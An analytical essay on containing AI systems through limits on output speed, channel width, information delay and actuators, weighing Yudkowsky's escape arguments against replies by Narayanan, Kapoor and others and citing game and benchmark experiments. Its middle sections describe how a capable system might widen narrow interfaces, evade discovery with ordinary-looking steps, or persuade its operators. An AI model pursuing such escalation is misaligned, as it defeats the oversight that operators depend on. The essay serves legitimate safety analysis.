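How quickly someone stops a system depends partly on whether people can keep up with what it writes. Language models write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. At 100 tokens a second, one agent writes about 4,500 words a minute. Keeping up would take 18 people reading 250 words a minute without a break, or 54 people in eight-hour shifts to cover the whole day.

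The figure of 250 is realistic. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. Reading faster can't solve the problem either, since an earlier review cited by Brysbaert concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

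Current models generate from about 50 to almost 1,000 tokens a second. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with a fast mode at roughly 2.5 times that speed. Models run much faster on specialised chips from Cerebras. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that uses these chips to run GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, and VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reported 981 for Kimi K2.6, a model whose weights are public.

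| Model and setting | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Readers needed at 250 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, highest reasoning setting | 52 | 2,340 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, highest reasoning setting | 79 | 3,555 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 132 | 5,940 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 33,750 | 135 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 44,145 | 177 |

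These numbers are for one copy. They overstate the problem somewhat, because much of what a model writes is reasoning that never leaves the computer, and a supervisor mainly needs to know what the system did. The purchasing agent might write thousands of words while choosing a supplier, but it places only one order a minute, and a person can read a 20-word order in about five seconds. Limiting actions can therefore make human review possible again without slowing the model's reasoning, but only if the reviewer can recognise a bad order from those 20 words.

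Faster models may also help the people responding. OpenAI reports that its engineers use Ultrafast mode to read logs and look for causes while a system is still failing, but it sells the service and gives no figures for the time saved. If an agent acts 14 times faster and people respond only twice as fast, the bound on the harm done before they respond still rises sevenfold.

### Slow thinking and deadlines

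A model that writes quickly may still be slow to answer because it reasons first. Artificial Analysis measured a wait of about 352 seconds before GPT-6 Astra began its answer at the highest reasoning setting, and about 3 seconds at the lowest. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* gives 208 seconds for the highest setting, so the measurements vary considerably.

Slow reasoning limits harm only when a task has a deadline. A model that needed six minutes or six hours to reason before each correction could not balance a pole, but either delay would hardly matter to someone using the model to write a fraudulent email.

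Suppose a model needs 20 hours of reasoning to work out how to exploit a flaw in some software, and the software's maker will fix the flaw in 10 days, or 240 hours. If the model is slowed by a factor of 10, it needs 200 hours and still finishes before the fix, but a factor of 20 raises that to 400 hours, which is too late. If nobody fixes the flaw, slowing the model only delays the exploit. Running many copies might also make up the lost time, if they can divide the work.

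People who want to rely on slow thinking therefore have to impose deadlines, for example by changing passwords every hour or ending each session after a day and erasing its notes. The need for deadlines is also the main weakness of caps on computing speed, which a later section covers. A patient system also causes a problem for the harm-before-stop formula, because nobody tries to stop a system until it does something noticeable. If the system spends a month quietly preparing and the operator counts only from the first sign of trouble, the time term leaves out that month.

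### Day-old information

Some proponents of input boxing have suggested letting a system act only on information that is at least, say, 24 hours old. Information loses value with age, so the system would be much worse at fast-moving tasks, such as exploiting the stock market.

How much a delay weakens the system depends on how quickly the relevant part of the world changes. If the error in a forecast doubles every hour, a day's delay multiplies it by about 17 million, which makes the forecast effectively useless. If the error doubles every month, the same delay increases it by about 2%. Day-old information would be useless for balancing a pole or using a password that changes hourly, but nearly as good as fresh information for designing a chemical or finding a flaw in software that nobody has updated this week.

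The delay would also slow trial and error. If each attempt depends on the result of the one before, a system that learns each result a day later needs 50 days to make 50 attempts. But it could make 50 independent attempts in one day and read all the results the next.

This protection makes a system much less useful for ordinary work. A coding assistant wouldn't see an error message until the next day, and a customer would wait a day for a reply. The operator would also have to delay every input, including what users type, because a single user could undo the protection by pasting in today's news. For most harms it seems better to delay the outputs. If an operator holds each order or deletion for a day, people have a day to cancel it, and the system can still work with current information. But this helps only if someone reviews the held actions, and it doesn't work for tasks that need an immediate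 response.

### Waits that the world imposes

Even without a deliberate limit, a system that thinks quickly has to wait for the things it acts on. Amodei makes this argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* about the benefits he expects from powerful AI. Growing cells or waiting for a chemical reaction can take days or weeks. Animal experiments can take months, and experiments on people often take years. Many experiments also have to run in sequence because each depends on the result of the last. Amodei concludes that a major project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that greater intelligence cannot shorten.

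Some of the waits come from a lack of data. Amodei's example is particle physics, which has many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Other waits come from institutional constraints, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials.

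He estimates that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal pace. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because too many experiments would have to succeed the first time. These are informed guesses, as he says, and he has no measurements of how an AI system would change the pace of a whole field.

The usual reply is that simulation and parallel work shorten some of these waits, and Amodei accepts much of it. He expects many discoveries to be independent, so that laboratories could pursue them at the same time, and he thinks better cell models or simulations might reduce the need for repeated trials. Suppose a project needs ten three-week experiments. They take 30 weeks in sequence, or 15 if the researchers can run them in pairs. If simulation then replaces three of the five pairs, the project takes 6 weeks.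 If even one real experiment is necessary, the project takes at least 3 weeks. A simulation also can't establish a fact about cells that neither the existing data nor known laws determine.

Some past delays had little to do with experiments. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but Amodei says it took another 25 years for people to realise they could use it to edit genes. Institutions can also move faster than usual. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks about two months would have been possible.

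Waits shrink further when the experiment is itself a computation. OpenAI says its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, and that Ultrafast mode is beginning to let them run several rounds in a working day. This is again the seller's description, without measurements.

*Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes the stronger objection that nobody can confidently rule out ways to speed up or get around most of the bottlenecks Amodei lists. This is a serious objection to using the bottlenecks as a safeguard, even though it doesn't show that such ways exist, because a safeguard has to hold against methods nobody has thought of yet. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, though not around physical laws.

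The waits also apply less to harm than to cures. A clinical trial delays a company that wants to sell a drug safely and legally, but someone making a poison doesn't need one. Amodei assumes an AI system that respects the law, and leaves systems that don't to a discussion of risks. Purely digital harm may involve no physical wait, as the PocketOS deletion shows. A harmful project that needs laboratory work or construction would still take time, perhaps weeks or months, and people could use that time to stop it if they knew about it.

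## The argument that a capable system would obtain wider channels, and the replies

The limits described so far protect people only while they stay in place. Capping a company's purchasing agent at one order a minute, for example, bounds the company's losses only if the agent can't place orders some other way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, argues that a sufficiently capable system would find another way. His best-known version of the argument is in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things a person's mind can. *AGI Ruin* claims that a system with high enough cognitive powers, given "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence", would have little difficulty reaching overpowering capabilities that no longer depend on human infrastructure.

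This is a claim about what such a system could do. Whether it would want to is a separate question.

### The claim as premises

Yudkowsky puts the claim in one sentence, but it needs at least five premises:

- AI systems can become far more capable than people at the tasks that matter here.
- Some useful first action fits through the channel the system starts with.
- Each gain makes a further gain possible, until the system can overpower any opposition.
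- It is physically possible for the system to stop needing human industry.
- Nobody notices and stops the process in time.

There is good evidence that human ability is not an upper limit. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the game of Go after about a day of playing against itself. But a Go program can play millions of games inside a computer, and the rules determine who won. Experiments on cells have neither advantage, so the example is much better evidence for tasks that a computer can simulate or check. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues more generally that, although some tasks have a limit nobody can beat, there is no reason to expect that limit to lie exactly where the best humans are.

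Many systems that write text for people clearly have a useful first action available. Yudkowsky thinks output that people look at is probably enough for a system much smarter than they are. His main biological illustration relies on a helper who doesn't know an AI is involved. He also counts channels that nobody authorised, so an operator can't answer him just by listing the permitted ones. The premise still fails for some systems. If Jackson's robot is alone in a sealed room with its ten objects, and nobody is watching, it has no useful first action.

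The premise that gains keep leading to further gains has the least support. Yudkowsky names ways this could happen, such as a system improving itself until it can do something it previously couldn't. He doesn't estimate how much each gain would contribute to the next.

To argue that an AI could become independent of human industry, Yudkowsky relies on analyses of the least that molecular-scale machines could do. Living cells show that tiny machines can copy themselves using sunlight and common chemicals, so the idea isn't absurd. He adds that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that he hears this less since the AI program AlphaFold 2. This is a fair warning against declaring a problem too hard, but AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and nobody has comparable data on machines that don't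 exist yet.

Yudkowsky argues that events won't by default unfold slowly enough for people to react easily. He is right that nothing guarantees they will, but the argument that a capable system would obtain wider channels requires the stronger claim that events will unfold too quickly for anyone to stop the process.

Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole claim only a 33% chance. That figure is too low, because the claim requires only that some route exists. If there were 100 independent routes with a 1% chance each, the chance that at least one worked would be 63%. Yudkowsky could therefore be wrong about his biological example and still be right overall. But the routes may not be independent. If all 100 need the same thing, such as a careless employee or an unguarded laboratory, removing it blocks them all. The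 disagreement is therefore largely about whether the routes depend on something in common that people can control.

### How much a fast reasoner could infer from little data

Yudkowsky had already illustrated the argument in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), in which humans stand for an AI system in a box. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern that delivers one bit per second to an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Over about a month and a half, 4,194,304 bits arrive and form a picture. The next picture comes ten years later. By the fifth, physicists understand the world it shows well enough to predict the picture almost exactly. The senders are slow, not very intelligent beings who are simulating the humans' universe on a computer. The humans eventually persuade them to grant internet access, and use it to start acting in the senders' world. The time from the first attempts at conversation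 to this point is three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans.

The story is partly a reply to people who find comfort in the fact that limited data can reveal only a limited amount. Yudkowsky accepts this limit, since each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, but he points out that the limit may be enormous. Picking one of a million equally likely theories takes only 20 bits, and a single picture in the story has over four million. Many of those bits are redundant, but the limit is still far beyond what scientists usually extract from their data.

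This is a sound argument against trusting a limit without working out its size. Yudkowsky also states that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with, which is the condition that keeps a randomly chosen password safe.

The story depends on an extreme assumption about speed. If three days for the senders are half a billion years for the humans, the humans think about 60 billion times faster. The ten years between pictures then last about 5 milliseconds for the senders. By their clock, they send about 190 pictures a second, or roughly 800 megabits per second. The senders would consider this a very good video link, and it is narrow only compared with how fast the humans think.

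If the AI system ran at 10 to 100 times human speed, as Amodei estimates, it would have at most half a second to think between pictures, instead of ten years. Running many copies could make up part of the difference, but only for work the copies can divide among themselves.

The humans also have a lot of data to act on. A million years pass before the senders tell them how to reply. If a picture arrives every ten years, they have 100,000 pictures by then, or about 52 gigabytes.

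The assumption that the humans start with prior knowledge has become more realistic since 2008. They already have advanced mathematics, cryptography, computers and the theory of evolution when the first bit arrives, and a modern language model likewise starts with much of what people have written. But even with half a billion years of thought, the humans still need other people's measurements, and they later read the senders' physics papers and learn from their experiments.

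The story is much weaker as evidence that a system would obtain wider channels. Yudkowsky simply has the senders agree to grant internet access, and explains that persuading them isn't difficult because they aren't very bright. A later section covers trials of AI persuasion that bear on whether real operators would agree.

### What would make the escalation hypothesis false

Jackson's recursive privilege escalation hypothesis, that an arbitrarily intelligent agent can generally keep widening a narrow interface, isolates the part of this argument that concerns channels. It would be false if most narrow interfaces offered no first widening. Jackson approaches this through a standard equation from control theory:

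x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Here x is the state of the world, A describes how it changes by itself, u is the command the agent sends and B describes its actuators. In a linear system like this one, he notes, choosing better commands can't add to the states the agent can reach, though it can help the agent reach them more efficiently. If an agent controls a heater in one of two rooms and no heat passes between them, no sequence of commands will warm the other room. In a non-linear system, however, better commands may reach new states. People are non-linear, since a slightly different sentence can get a completely different reaction.

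The equation can't settle the question in any case, because it assumes that B is fixed, and adding a robot to the fleet would change B. Proving that an agent can't reach some state with its present actuators therefore doesn't prove that the agent can't get new ones, unless the model also includes the people and machines that could supply them.

The hypothesis would also be false if each widening helped less than the last. Suppose an interface starts with a width of 1 and successive rounds add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The agent can keep widening it forever, but the width never reaches 2. If every round doubled the width instead, ten rounds would multiply it by 1,024. Which case is more realistic probably depends on the organisation. Returns should shrink where each new permission needs a more senior person's approval than the last, and grow where a single account gives access to everything.

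No one can test an arbitrarily intelligent agent, and the word "generally" allows exceptions, so no single experiment could refute the hypothesis. But researchers could test a weaker version by giving successively stronger models the same narrow interface and recording how often each obtains access that nobody gave it. If the rate rises with ability on every interface they try, the hypothesis looks more likely. If the rate stays at zero on some interface across several generations of models, that interface is probably a useful barrier, at least for systems not much stronger than those tested.

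### Four replies and how well they hold up

The most direct reply to Yudkowsky is that a system's first step has to fit through the channel it already has. This is true, but low bandwidth alone rarely prevents that step. At one bit per English character, a 500-word email contains about 3,000 bits, so a channel of one bit per second could carry it in 50 minutes. The reply is much stronger when the channel restricts what the outputs can mean. A system that can only send "left" and "right" to a motor can't send an email at any speed, unless someone has connected the channel to something that treats those commands as text.

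Another reply is that physical work needs people, materials and supply chains. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where it needs new robots or refitted factories, but thinks AI's intellectual and bureaucratic help can overcome them. A system could also get people to do the work without knowing whom they were working for, as in Yudkowsky's example. These answers seem right about single projects but are less convincing about replacing human industry altogether, which would involve mines, power stations and chip factories. Until a system could do without these, destroying the society that runs them would also shut down the system's own computers. That gives some protection against a system that plans for its own survival, but none against one that makes a mistake or doesn't care about surviving. The reply also doesn't apply to purely digital harm,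 which needs no new supply chain.

Other people, with their own machines, would also respond to a system's attempts to widen its interfaces, and each attempt is a chance for someone to notice. If every step carries an independent 10% risk of discovery, a ten-step plan has about a 65% chance of being discovered before it is complete. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders can use AI too, for example to find and repair flaws in their software before an attacker exploits them.

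The reply is that a highly capable system would choose steps that look like ordinary work. If each step carries a 1% risk of discovery, the same plan has only about a 10% chance of being caught. The AI Futures Project compares a superintelligent adversary to a national intelligence agency. Good passwords and suspicion of strange emails will stop most criminals, but not an agency determined to reach a particular person. The comparison is fair if the AI system is far more capable than any other. The attacker loses much of that advantage if many organisations have systems of similar ability and can trust them.

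The fourth reply is that Yudkowsky never gives a number for "medium bandwidth". His remark about output that people look at suggests that he means ordinary text, in which case the human rate of about 10 bits per second is presumably enough. He could answer that the exact figure doesn't matter, because any useful assistant will exceed it. That is adequate for a warning about chatbots but not for a scientific claim, because "sufficiently high cognitive powers" has no number either. Whenever a system fails to widen its interface, a supporter can say that it wasn't capable enough or that its channel was too narrow. Testing the claim would require specifying how wide a channel a system of a given ability needs.

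### Power or intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policy should target a system's channels and permissions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that the property that matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

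They describe a chain in which growing capabilities give AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so they want to prevent even very capable systems from acquiring enough power to cause a catastrophe. Their methods come largely from existing engineering. They include circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, designs that make actions reversible, and the principle of least privilege, which gives each system only the access its task requires.

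Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Most people mean something else by the word, and a system might have a great deal of intelligence in their sense without having power like Stalin's.

The main criticism is that intelligence tends to bring power, so the two won't stay separate for long. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) grants Patel's point that the most powerful people aren't the cleverest, but replies that they make up for it by hiring clever people, and that an AI system could likewise hire people and other AI systems. The comparison seems to run in the wrong direction, because a president who hires physicists uses power to obtain intelligence, while a confined AI system would have to use intelligence to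 obtain power, without a president's money or authority. The essay's better argument is that humans got their technology through intelligence. This does show intelligence leading to power, though it took many generations of people who could freely experiment on the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. The essay also objects that this is true by construction, since any improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the person using it. It cites chess, where human-computer teams were once thought to beat the strongest computers, but where the human stopped contributing anything around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that humans in chess can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few other areas. The objection matters for control because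 a supervisor who always defers adds no protection.

In a follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI's power are external, so a system can't overcome them by improving its own design. For example, a cleverer system doesn't make a clinical trial finish sooner. This is correct, but a system could also try to change the limits themselves. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent systems to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. The strength of an external limit would then depend partly on how easily a system can persuade the people who maintain it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

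The two sides are closer on policy than their titles suggest. The AI Futures Project agrees that controls are valuable while AI is near human level and might work indefinitely if AI stayed there, but it doubts that AI will. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves recursively. Restricting the power of present systems therefore looks like good policy on either view. The case for relying on restrictions alone weakens as systems become more capable, and so better at defeating them.

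### Designs that rely on a narrow output

Some researchers have proposed making the narrow interface part of the system's purpose by building an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed this design in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. The danger remains because people act on the answers. An oracle that writes free text has the same output channel as a chatbot, so its safety depends on who reads the text and what they do with it.

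A stricter design limits the oracle to a short list of answers that people wrote beforehand. With eight possible answers, each reply carries at most 3 bits, so no single reply can contain a persuasive message or a design that its readers don't understand.

The same restriction makes the oracle less useful. A doctor could ask it to choose among eight known treatments, but it could not propose a ninth or explain its choice. At about one bit per character, a 200-word explanation contains about 1,200 bits and would take 400 of these three-bit replies. A computer program of 10,000 characters would take 10,000 yes-or-no answers, or about three weeks of questions at one a minute for eight hours a day. Asking that many questions would also let the oracle output 10,000 bits, which would remove much of the protection. An operator who relies on narrow answers therefore has to limit the number of answers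 as well as the length of each.

But usefulness doesn't always fall in proportion to bandwidth. Suppose chemists have a list of a million candidate materials and need a day to test each one. An oracle needs only twenty bits to name the most promising candidate. If it is right, the chemists find out in a day instead of spending up to 2,700 years testing the list. Narrow answers work best when people can list the options in advance and check the result safely. They work badly when people can't check the answer. If regulators ask whether a drug is safe and trust the reply without checking it, one wrong bit can harm everyone who takes the drug.

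Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a looser arrangement in 2012. As *Bounded AI might be viable* recounts, his "Tool AI" would calculate the best action and display it for a person to carry out, much as a map program suggests a route. This allows much more output than a list of eight answers. The usual objection is that a system that acts by itself is more useful in many domains, so its owners have an incentive to let it act. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about requiring human approval for every action: either the person becomes a rubber stamp, or a less safe competitor wins. (A later section describes how users loosen such limits in practice.)

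Bounded AI is meant to keep more of the benefits by allowing a system to have large effects, but only inside a chosen domain and under constraints that prevent serious damage there. Its proponents hope there is a "Goldilocks Zone" of capabilities, high enough to deliver the main benefits of superintelligence but too low in other respects for the system to escape its limits. They want developers to state, for every system, how large its effects could be and how easily people could interrupt them, both inside and outside the domain.

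One of their examples is a laboratory assistant that searches the scientific literature for possible drugs and tests them on cells. It would need to know a lot of chemistry, but its developers would try to keep it from being good at persuading people or copying itself to other computers, since it would need neither ability. A trustworthy person or a simpler automated system would also check each experiment before it began.

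A coding agent is a much harder case, because its required and forbidden abilities overlap. To write secure software it must understand security flaws, and that knowledge would also help it insert them. Yudkowsky makes a general version of this objection in *AGI Ruin*, saying that nobody can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones. The proponents of Bounded AI recognise the problem and call such domains "high-risk". They exclude automating AI safety research as a whole, because people don't understand that domain well enough to set the bounds.

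Their evidence that developers can separate abilities is also limited. AlphaFold is useful in biology but can do little else, which shows that developers can separate abilities in some specialised systems. For general models, the proponents relied on the uneven abilities they saw in early 2025, when a model that could answer doctoral-level questions still played noughts and crosses badly. They warned that this unevenness might not last. They also acknowledged that controls developers add after training work only if the model isn't capable enough to get around them.

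One unusual proposal is to train a scientific AI entirely on text translated into Sumerian, then let it communicate only through a weaker model that translates medical content into English and refuses everything else. The AI could still write at length, so people would lose much less than if it could only choose from a list of eight answers. But the protection would depend on whether the weaker model could recognise a harmful passage in a medical report, and a narrow channel is attractive because it avoids that kind of judgement.

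Yudkowsky also objects that none of these designs would stop someone else from building a dangerous system. A sponge is very safe, he says, but having one would not prevent another company from destroying the world six months later. This is a strong objection to treating oracles or Bounded AI as a complete solution, but these designs could still make the systems that use them safer. Proponents of Bounded AI hope that a sufficiently profitable alternative would weaken the race towards unrestricted systems. Their systems would have to be nearly as useful as the unrestricted ones, which the safety restrictions make harder to achieve.

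## Experiments that change a system's interface or speed and nothing else

Experimenters can measure how much ability a restriction removes by keeping a model fixed and changing one thing around it, such as how often it may act, how much it remembers or how much it may write. In some of the best-known experiments, the researchers also retrained the system under each limit. Those experiments measure what a system can learn to do within a limit, which may be much more than an existing system can do when the limit is first imposed.

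### Video games with deliberate limits

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a map they can only partly see. Before 2019, the most successful programs had abilities no person has, such as issuing tens of thousands of commands a minute or viewing the whole map at once. These advantages did not make up for poor strategy. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), the programs had not beaten a professional, or even a strong casual player.

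Vinyals and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, built AlphaStar to play the video game StarCraft II and gave it limits modelled on a person's. It could take at most 22 actions in each five-second window, or 264 a minute. It saw in full only the part of the map that its camera showed, and moving the camera counted as an action. It took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw. It also decided in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be slow to notice something unexpected. Within these limits, it ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's European server.

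The team then varied the cap on actions, training a separate agent under each cap in a simplified version of the experiment with one map, one match-up and limited training. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. A gap of 200 points means about three wins in four. The last column below is calculated from the published ratings using the usual Elo formula.

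| Cap compared with the normal one | Actions per minute | Elo rating | Expected wins against the agent with the normal cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | about 0% |
| 10% | 26 | 1,145 | 9% |
| 25% | 66 | 1,419 | 33% |
| 50% | 132 | 1,536 | 49% |
| 100% | 264 | 1,540 | 50% |
| 200% | 528 | 1,411 | 32% |
| No cap | unlimited | 1,392 | 30% |

Halving the cap barely affected the agent's strength, but cutting it to a tenth weakened the agent considerably. Even then, the agent was rated 542 points above the strongest built-in opponent the team tested, which implies it would win about 96% of games against that opponent. So the cap that made the agent lose to its equals would hardly have helped a weak opponent.

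Raising the cap can't lower the best possible play, because an agent with a higher cap, or none, can still play exactly as a more tightly capped one does. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that ratings drop at the top of the range because the faster agents spent more of their training refining small-scale fighting and less learning varied strategies. The ratings therefore partly reflect what each agent happened to learn. Capping an agent trained without limits would probably hurt its play more than the table implies, at least until it had practised under the cap.

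The camera restriction mattered most for agents with little training. Among agents that had only learned to imitate human games, those without the restriction beat the built-in opponent 96% of the time and those with it 87%, so the restriction more than tripled their losses. But in an earlier comparison, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reported that after a week of further training by playing, an agent with the camera was almost as strong as one that could see everything its units could see. The practice seems to have made up for most of the disadvantage of a narrower view.

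In matches that DeepMind announced in January 2019, a version of AlphaStar without the camera restriction beat the professionals TLO and MaNa by five games to none each. It averaged 277 actions a minute against MaNa's 390, and took 350 milliseconds on average to respond. DeepMind concluded that it had won through better decisions, not faster clicks, quicker reactions or its wider view. This is only partly convincing, because DeepMind later added that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's, and a few seconds of precise control can decide a battle. Such bursts don't show up in an average, but a cap on actions in every five-second window limits them. MaNa also won an exhibition match against a prototype that had to use the camera, but that prototype had trained for only seven days, so the camera may not have been the reason it lost.

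In April 2019, the AI system OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 at Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives its average reaction time as 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for a typical person responding to something they see. The system chose an action about 7.5 times a second.

OpenAI Five's bigger advantage may have been its view. At every step it received about 16,000 values covering what its team could see, while a human player has to click around the map to collect the same information. Berner and colleagues don't believe this significantly biased the comparison with people, but the AlphaStar camera results give some reason to doubt that. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 that the human teams abandoned. These results are for one reaction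 time, so they can't show how much a slower one would have weakened its play.

### Chess with less time or fewer pieces

Limiting a chess engine's thinking time is a limit on speed, even though playing chess well doesn't require quick reactions. Chess programmers have long used a rough rule that doubling an engine's thinking time adds about 50 to 70 Elo points, with smaller gains when it already has plenty of time. At 60 points per doubling, an engine with a thousandth of its usual time would lose about 600 points. It would score about 3% against itself at full speed but would probably still beat most people.

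Another way to handicap an engine is to remove some of its pieces before the game starts, which chess players call giving odds. This resembles removing some of a system's actuators. Sadler's *GM David Navara* (2024) describes how the engine Leela Chess Zero played the Czech grandmaster David Navara in March 2024 without one of its knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a later version with a larger handicap, which gives up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights. The organiser offered $300 to the first titled player rated over 2500 at fast chess to come out ahead over 30 games in a row. The offer shows what the organiser expected, but such a small prize doesn't prove that the challenge is hard.

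Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) provides a little more evidence from games in which people started with an extra rook. Nobody won one of these games with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured by another engine, and some people lost with scores of 90% to 92%. The scores are biased, because accuracy falls whenever a move lowers the player's estimated chance of winning, and anyone who loses from a winning position must have made such moves. The description of how Leela won is more useful. It kept the position complicated, gradually reduced its disadvantage, and waited until a serious mistake made the game close. When Leela started without one or two of its knights, its results were mixed, partly because there were few games.

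A perfect chess player with an extra rook would beat any engine. Leela's skill makes up for the missing rook only because its opponents make mistakes, especially when they are short of time. If this carries over to other settings, removing a system's actuators will protect people least when they are careless, hurried or facing something they don't understand.

### The same model with a better memory

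ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which the player has to work out, without instructions, what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The score depends partly on how many actions a player uses, so 62.7% doesn't mean the model solved 62.7% of the games.

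The harnesses differed in what they carried over from one request to the next. A language model keeps nothing between requests, so its harness has to pass along whatever it will need. ARC Prize's Standard harness passes along only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model, preserves the model's hidden reasoning, and shortens long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

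| Reasoning effort | Score in the Standard harness | Score in the Provider Adapter | How much less the adapter run cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 34% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 51% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 54% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 60% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 44% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 53% |

The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the same level, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same reasoning level, the adapter's better memory also cut token use by 49% and made runs about 3.66 times faster.

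Differences this large make it easy to mistake a change of harness for a change of model. Many news reports, including one by The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

The adapter gave Astra no new sensor and no new way to act on the games, so an operator who listed only sensors and actuators would have missed the change. Astra performed better with the adapter, but outside testers had less to check, because ARC Prize could not see the reasoning that the adapter preserved, whereas anyone can read the notes that the standard harness carries forward.

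ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code in an isolated sandbox. For a maze game with guards, Astra started with a program that found routes, then added rules for combat, a model of the guards' patrols and a script that compared its predictions with what happened. It built similar tools for other games. Because a system that can run code can make more tools, anyone who counts only the tools it was given can badly underestimate what it will have. ARC Prize treats these runs as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. ARC Prize saw no sign that Astra tried to get out of the sandbox.

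### Larger token budgets

Testers usually stop an AI agent after a fixed number of tokens, counting what it reads as well as what it writes. This keeps tests affordable, and until late 2025 the limit made little difference because most models soon got stuck anyway.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular raised the token limit on some of their private hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Chess engines similarly need more and more time for equal gains. Even with the limit at 50 million tokens, an average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than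 $60, which is little for anyone with a serious purpose.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader experiment, with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI and five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model attempted each task ten times, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. When the conversation grew too long, the software replaced its earlier parts with the model's own summary of them. The model could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the attempts, the software returned whether each answer was right (or, in medicine, a partial score), and in the other half it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

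Performance on some benchmarks kept rising well past the usual token budgets. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two sets of software tasks. On maths and academic questions, the gain was about 22% with budgets of up to 5 million tokens. In medicine, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

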